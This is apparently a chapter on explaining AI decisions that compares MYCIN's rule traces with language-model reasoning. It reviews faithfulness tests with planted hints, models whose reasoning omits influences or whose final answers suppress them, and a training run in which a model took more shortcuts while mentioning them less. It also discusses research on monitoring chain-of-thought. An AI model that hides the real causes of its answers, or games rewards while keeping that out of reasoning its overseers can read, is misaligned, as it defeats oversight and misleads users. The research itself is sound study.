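MYCIN's answer to WHY was an English version of the rule the engine was applying. A language model, like the bank's neural network, has no such rule to display, and the reasons it gives are more of its output. Many models write out their working before the answer, which is called a chain of thought. A model can also answer first and give reasons when asked, which is called a self-explanation. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) distinguishes the two by whether the explanation comes before or after the answer.

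The order matters because the model predicts each piece of text from the text before it. Working written before the answer can affect it, but a self-explanation comes too late to do so. At best it is a reconstruction, like the ones researchers argued about in the 1990s.

Even a model's written reasoning may leave out something that influenced its answer. *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* (2025) reports that models often copy partial decisions from their reasoning into both the answer and the explanation, so the two agree closely. But if the reasoning omits an influence, the explanation can omit it too and still agree with the answer.

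*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls self-explanations "questionably faithful" and adds that the same model can give different answers and reasons for the same input. One run is therefore weak evidence about whether a model's explanations are faithful. MYCIN would have printed the same rule every time it was given the same facts.

### Planting a hint

The commonest test of written reasoning adds something to the question that ought not to affect the answer, then checks whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions from two standard exams:

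1. The model answers the question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence about a Stanford professor who believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. For those cases only, another language model reads the written reasoning and judges whether it relied on the hint.

The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of those with a written hint. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size made little difference.

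Young also scored the cases another way, by searching for telltale words such as "professor" and sending the unclear cases to a panel of three models. The overall figure rose to 82.6%, and for some hints the two methods barely agree:

| What the hint claimed about the wrong answer | Cases | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
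| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody got it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A model could write that the professor favours C and that it will check, then argue for C on chemical grounds. The word search would count that as an acknowledgement, but a judge asking whether the argument depended on the professor might not. Rates from different studies are hard to compare because the studies count acknowledgements differently. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39% of influential hints, while Young got 74.8% for the same model. Young attributes the higher rate to more explicit hints, a looser standard and possible updates to the model.

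By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suspects that models suppress the information, but the final answers are also much shorter, and the test does not show whether suppression or brevity explains the difference. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer will usually not find out about the hint.

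MYCIN would have passed a version of this test, because it listed the user's suggestion of E. coli among its evidence for that organism.

Planted hints are artificial, and unfaithful reasoning seems to be less common without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked models in separate conversations whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. The rate reached 13% for one model in commercial use, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. This method detects only contradictory answers, so a model could pass it and still misreport its reasons.

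*Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the ideas in a question that most affect a model's answer with the ideas named in the model's explanation. In tests on three models, some plausible explanations named the wrong influences.

### Is a missing reason a false one?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any account in ordinary language has to compress what the model did, so it will leave things out. Their title is a reply to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Fazl Barez and colleagues, which accepted that written reasoning is useful for communication and monitoring but warned against relying on it alone.

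They first repeated the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the reasoning failed it. They then ran two other tests on the reasoning that had failed. In one, they replaced all of the reasoning with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with one kind of hint, which showed that the reasoning had contributed to those answers. In the other, they altered the model's weights to remove a single step of reasoning, and the answer often changed then too.

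They also measured how much of a hint's effect passed through the reasoning. Let p be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. The direct effect is the change in p when the hint is added to the question but the reasoning stays the same. The indirect effect is the change in p when the question stays the same but the reasoning is replaced with what the model wrote after seeing the hint. For example, if p rises from 0.10 to 0.30 with only the hint added, and from 0.10 to 0.25 with only the reasoning replaced, the direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.15. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three models, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

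So the written reasoning had some effect on the answer. But this doesn't help the reader much. If a sentence about a professor leads a model to write a chemical argument for C, and the argument then leads it to choose C, the argument is a real cause of the answer. A reader who finds the argument convincing still doesn't know that the model would have chosen B without that sentence.

Another of their results is weaker than it looks. They sampled many answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k samples would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, it reached nearly 90% at k = 16, which they take as a sign that much of the silence was incompleteness. The formula is

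1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where n is the number of samples that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. If only 4 samples out of 32 mention the hint, the result at k = 16 is already 0.95. A model that stays silent seven times out of eight would therefore score very well, and a user normally reads one answer. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the curves stayed almost flat for the other hints, so the measure does distinguish hints that a model can report from hints that it can't.

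They also looked inside the models with a method called the logit lens, which decodes a model's intermediate results as if they were its final output. In cases where the written reasoning contained neither "Stanford" nor "professor", words connected with the hint appeared among the five most likely words at some intermediate stages. They turned up near the word "answer", after "however", and at the start of numbered steps. The written reasoning therefore left out something that was present in the computation behind it. They examined only the places where such words appeared, so the analysis doesn't show how common this is.

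Their automatic judge was poor at spotting mentions of the hint, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. They repeated the two follow-up tests on reasoning that contained no hint words, and the findings held.

### When training changes the reasoning

How faithfully a language model's written reasoning explains its answer can change during training without anyone intending it, whereas the fidelity of an expert system's rule trace depends on the program's design and stays the same until somebody changes the code.

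*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or getting a high score without doing the task, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words connected with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

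Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, also quotes the report as saying that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26% over the run, and that talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Anyone who judged the model by the words in its reasoning would have thought the problem had more than halved. The run was small and not part of any released model, but Google gives it as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

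*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that the chance to read a model's reasoning might not last, and recommended monitoring that reasoning alongside other safety methods. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports the warning. Models that predict text better can solve more problems without writing anything down, and some kinds of training make a model better at controlling what its reasoning contains. OpenAI expects both to make more intelligent systems harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

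Training can also make a model's reasoning more useful to a monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model for reasoning that carries information about its output. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor, and it became more useful in all three. The reward favours reasoning that lets a reader predict what the model will do, which helps a user decide how far to rely on the model. But such reasoning could still leave out some of what caused the answer.

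### Letting a rule system decide and a language model explain

A designer can avoid some of these problems by having a rule-based program make the decision and a language model describe it. The trace then matches the computation, as MYCIN's did, but the language model may still describe the trace inaccurately.

Hattrori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara (2025), in *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps*, apply the idea to mathematics. They start with a formal proof that a computer has checked. A language model puts each step into words, then summarises the steps by following the structure of the proof. They compared the results with proofs in an undergraduate textbook and concluded that the method can produce readable and accurate text. However, the computer checks only the formal proof, not the English version.

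*Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) also describes a way to check the prose. Its audit requires that the stated contributions add up to the stated estimate and that every number in the text can be traced to the calculation. For the refused loan, the audit would check that the text gives the typical score of 70, the −19 for income and the −5 for time in the job, and that these add up to 46. It would catch an invented figure but not a made-up reason for the −19, since that contains no number.

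Medical programs have begun to use the same division of labour. *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (2026) describes a program in which a language model receives the facts, rule applications and weights behind a diagnosis and writes them up as a proof. A language model also extracts the rules from clinical texts, and physicians correct them. An explanation could therefore report a rule accurately even if no expert had ever held it.

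*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) is the largest test of such explanations, with 141,750 scored. It covers seven rule systems, which either control access to software or decide who qualifies for US benefits such as food assistance. Each of 20 language models received the rules, a request and the decision to refuse it, and had to explain the refusal. They did not receive a record of which rules had fired, so the task was harder than translating a trace.

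In one case, a family applied for public housing. Its assets were over the $100,000 limit and it owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a refusal. A model explained that the assets were over the limit and cited the right regulation. The explanation was true, but it didn't mention the home, so a family that reduced its assets and applied again would still be refused.

Arunkumar V tested whether changing the facts that an explanation cites could reverse the decision. When several independent rules refuse a request, an explanation that gives only one true reason almost never passes this test, because the other rules still refuse the request. In such cases, the small open models' explanations passed 23% to 70% of the time, and those of the five strongest commercial models passed 92% to 99%. With four or more independent reasons, the commercial models averaged 84%.

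Two changes to the prompt made a large difference:

- **Asking for every rule.** One added sentence helped all 14 open models that had room to improve, by between 14 and 61 percentage points. Their explanations became longer.
- **Supplying the reasons.** When the prompt contained every reason, worked out from the rules by an exact program, three small models averaged 95%.

Taking the rules away had the opposite effect. One of the best open models fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% on the housing cases. It still wrote explanations, but it could base them only on the request and the decision.

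Passing this test means only that some change to the cited facts would work. When three small models had to tell people exactly what to change, following their advice precisely worked in 17% to 21% of cases.

Arunkumar V also had three language models grade the explanations. The models gave high marks to between 84% and 89% of them when asked whether the reasons were correct, but those marks predicted which explanations would help little better than chance. The best of the three was almost always right when asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work.

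A program that prints its trace can make the same mistake. *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems* (2025) describes short explanations that show only the rule immediately responsible, such as one saying that an applicant's debt was too high for their income. The explanation reports that rule accurately, but an applicant who also fails another rule will learn about it only after the next refusal. MYCIN's answers to "Why didn't you ...?" covered every relevant rule, which is closer to what Arunkumar V recommends.

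### Question 15 again

MYCIN's question 15 was whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital. A doctor could have the same conversation today, either with a language model working alone or with one attached to MYCIN's rules and history tree.

| The doctor's question | Language model alone | Language model with the rules and history tree | What could check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as hospital-acquired? | A definition, based on patterns in its training text | The same, unless a builder has stored a definition | The meaning that the rule's author intended |
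| Why do you want to know? | A medical reason that sounds right | RULE037, with the conditions already met | Alone: rerun the case with each answer. With the rules: compare the prose with RULE037 |
| How do you know that the organism is facultative? | An account written when the doctor asks | RULE027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic | Alone: the patient's record. With the rules: the history tree |

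A present-day model answers What questions much better than MYCIN did. A common definition counts an infection as hospital-acquired if it starts at least 48 hours after admission. But if a patient fell ill after 40 hours, the doctor would need to know what RULE037's author meant, and couldn't learn that from general medical text. A stored definition like those in EES would still be useful here.

Why is harder because it covers two requests. One is that the doctor may want to know what the program will do with the answer. With the rules attached, the model can point to RULE037, and a simple program can confirm that the prose gives the rule's conditions and its 0.8 correctly. A model working alone has no rule behind its question, but researchers could still test its stated reason by running the case many times with each answer to question 15. If the list of likely organisms stayed the same,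 the fact did not matter, whatever reason the model gave.

The doctor may instead want to know why the place of infection matters. MYCIN's rules did not include a reason, but a language model can offer one. It might write that hospital infections involve a wider range of bacteria, so an infection acquired outside a hospital points more strongly to the enterobacteriaceae. The doctor could check that claim with a specialist or in a textbook. The reason would still be a reconstruction, like REX's, because the engine would draw the same conclusion without it. If the interface labelled the reason as background and kept it apart from the rule, the doctor could use both.

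An answer to How depends more on the record of the system's steps than on its wording. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) describes a system for following clinical guidelines in which a language model extracts the facts from the patient's notes and fixed rules do the rest. Because the rules run without a language model, the same facts always lead to the same steps, and a doctor can inspect each one. Two language models helped to write the rules, which the researchers then tested and reviewed by hand.

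That arrangement spares doctors the typing that MYCIN required, but it adds a source of mistakes. MYCIN's "You said so" was an adequate answer because the doctor had typed in the laboratory result. A language model that takes the result from the notes may misread them, and every later step will then follow correctly from the wrong fact. A useful answer to HOW would therefore quote the line in the notes from which the model took the result, so that the doctor could check it.
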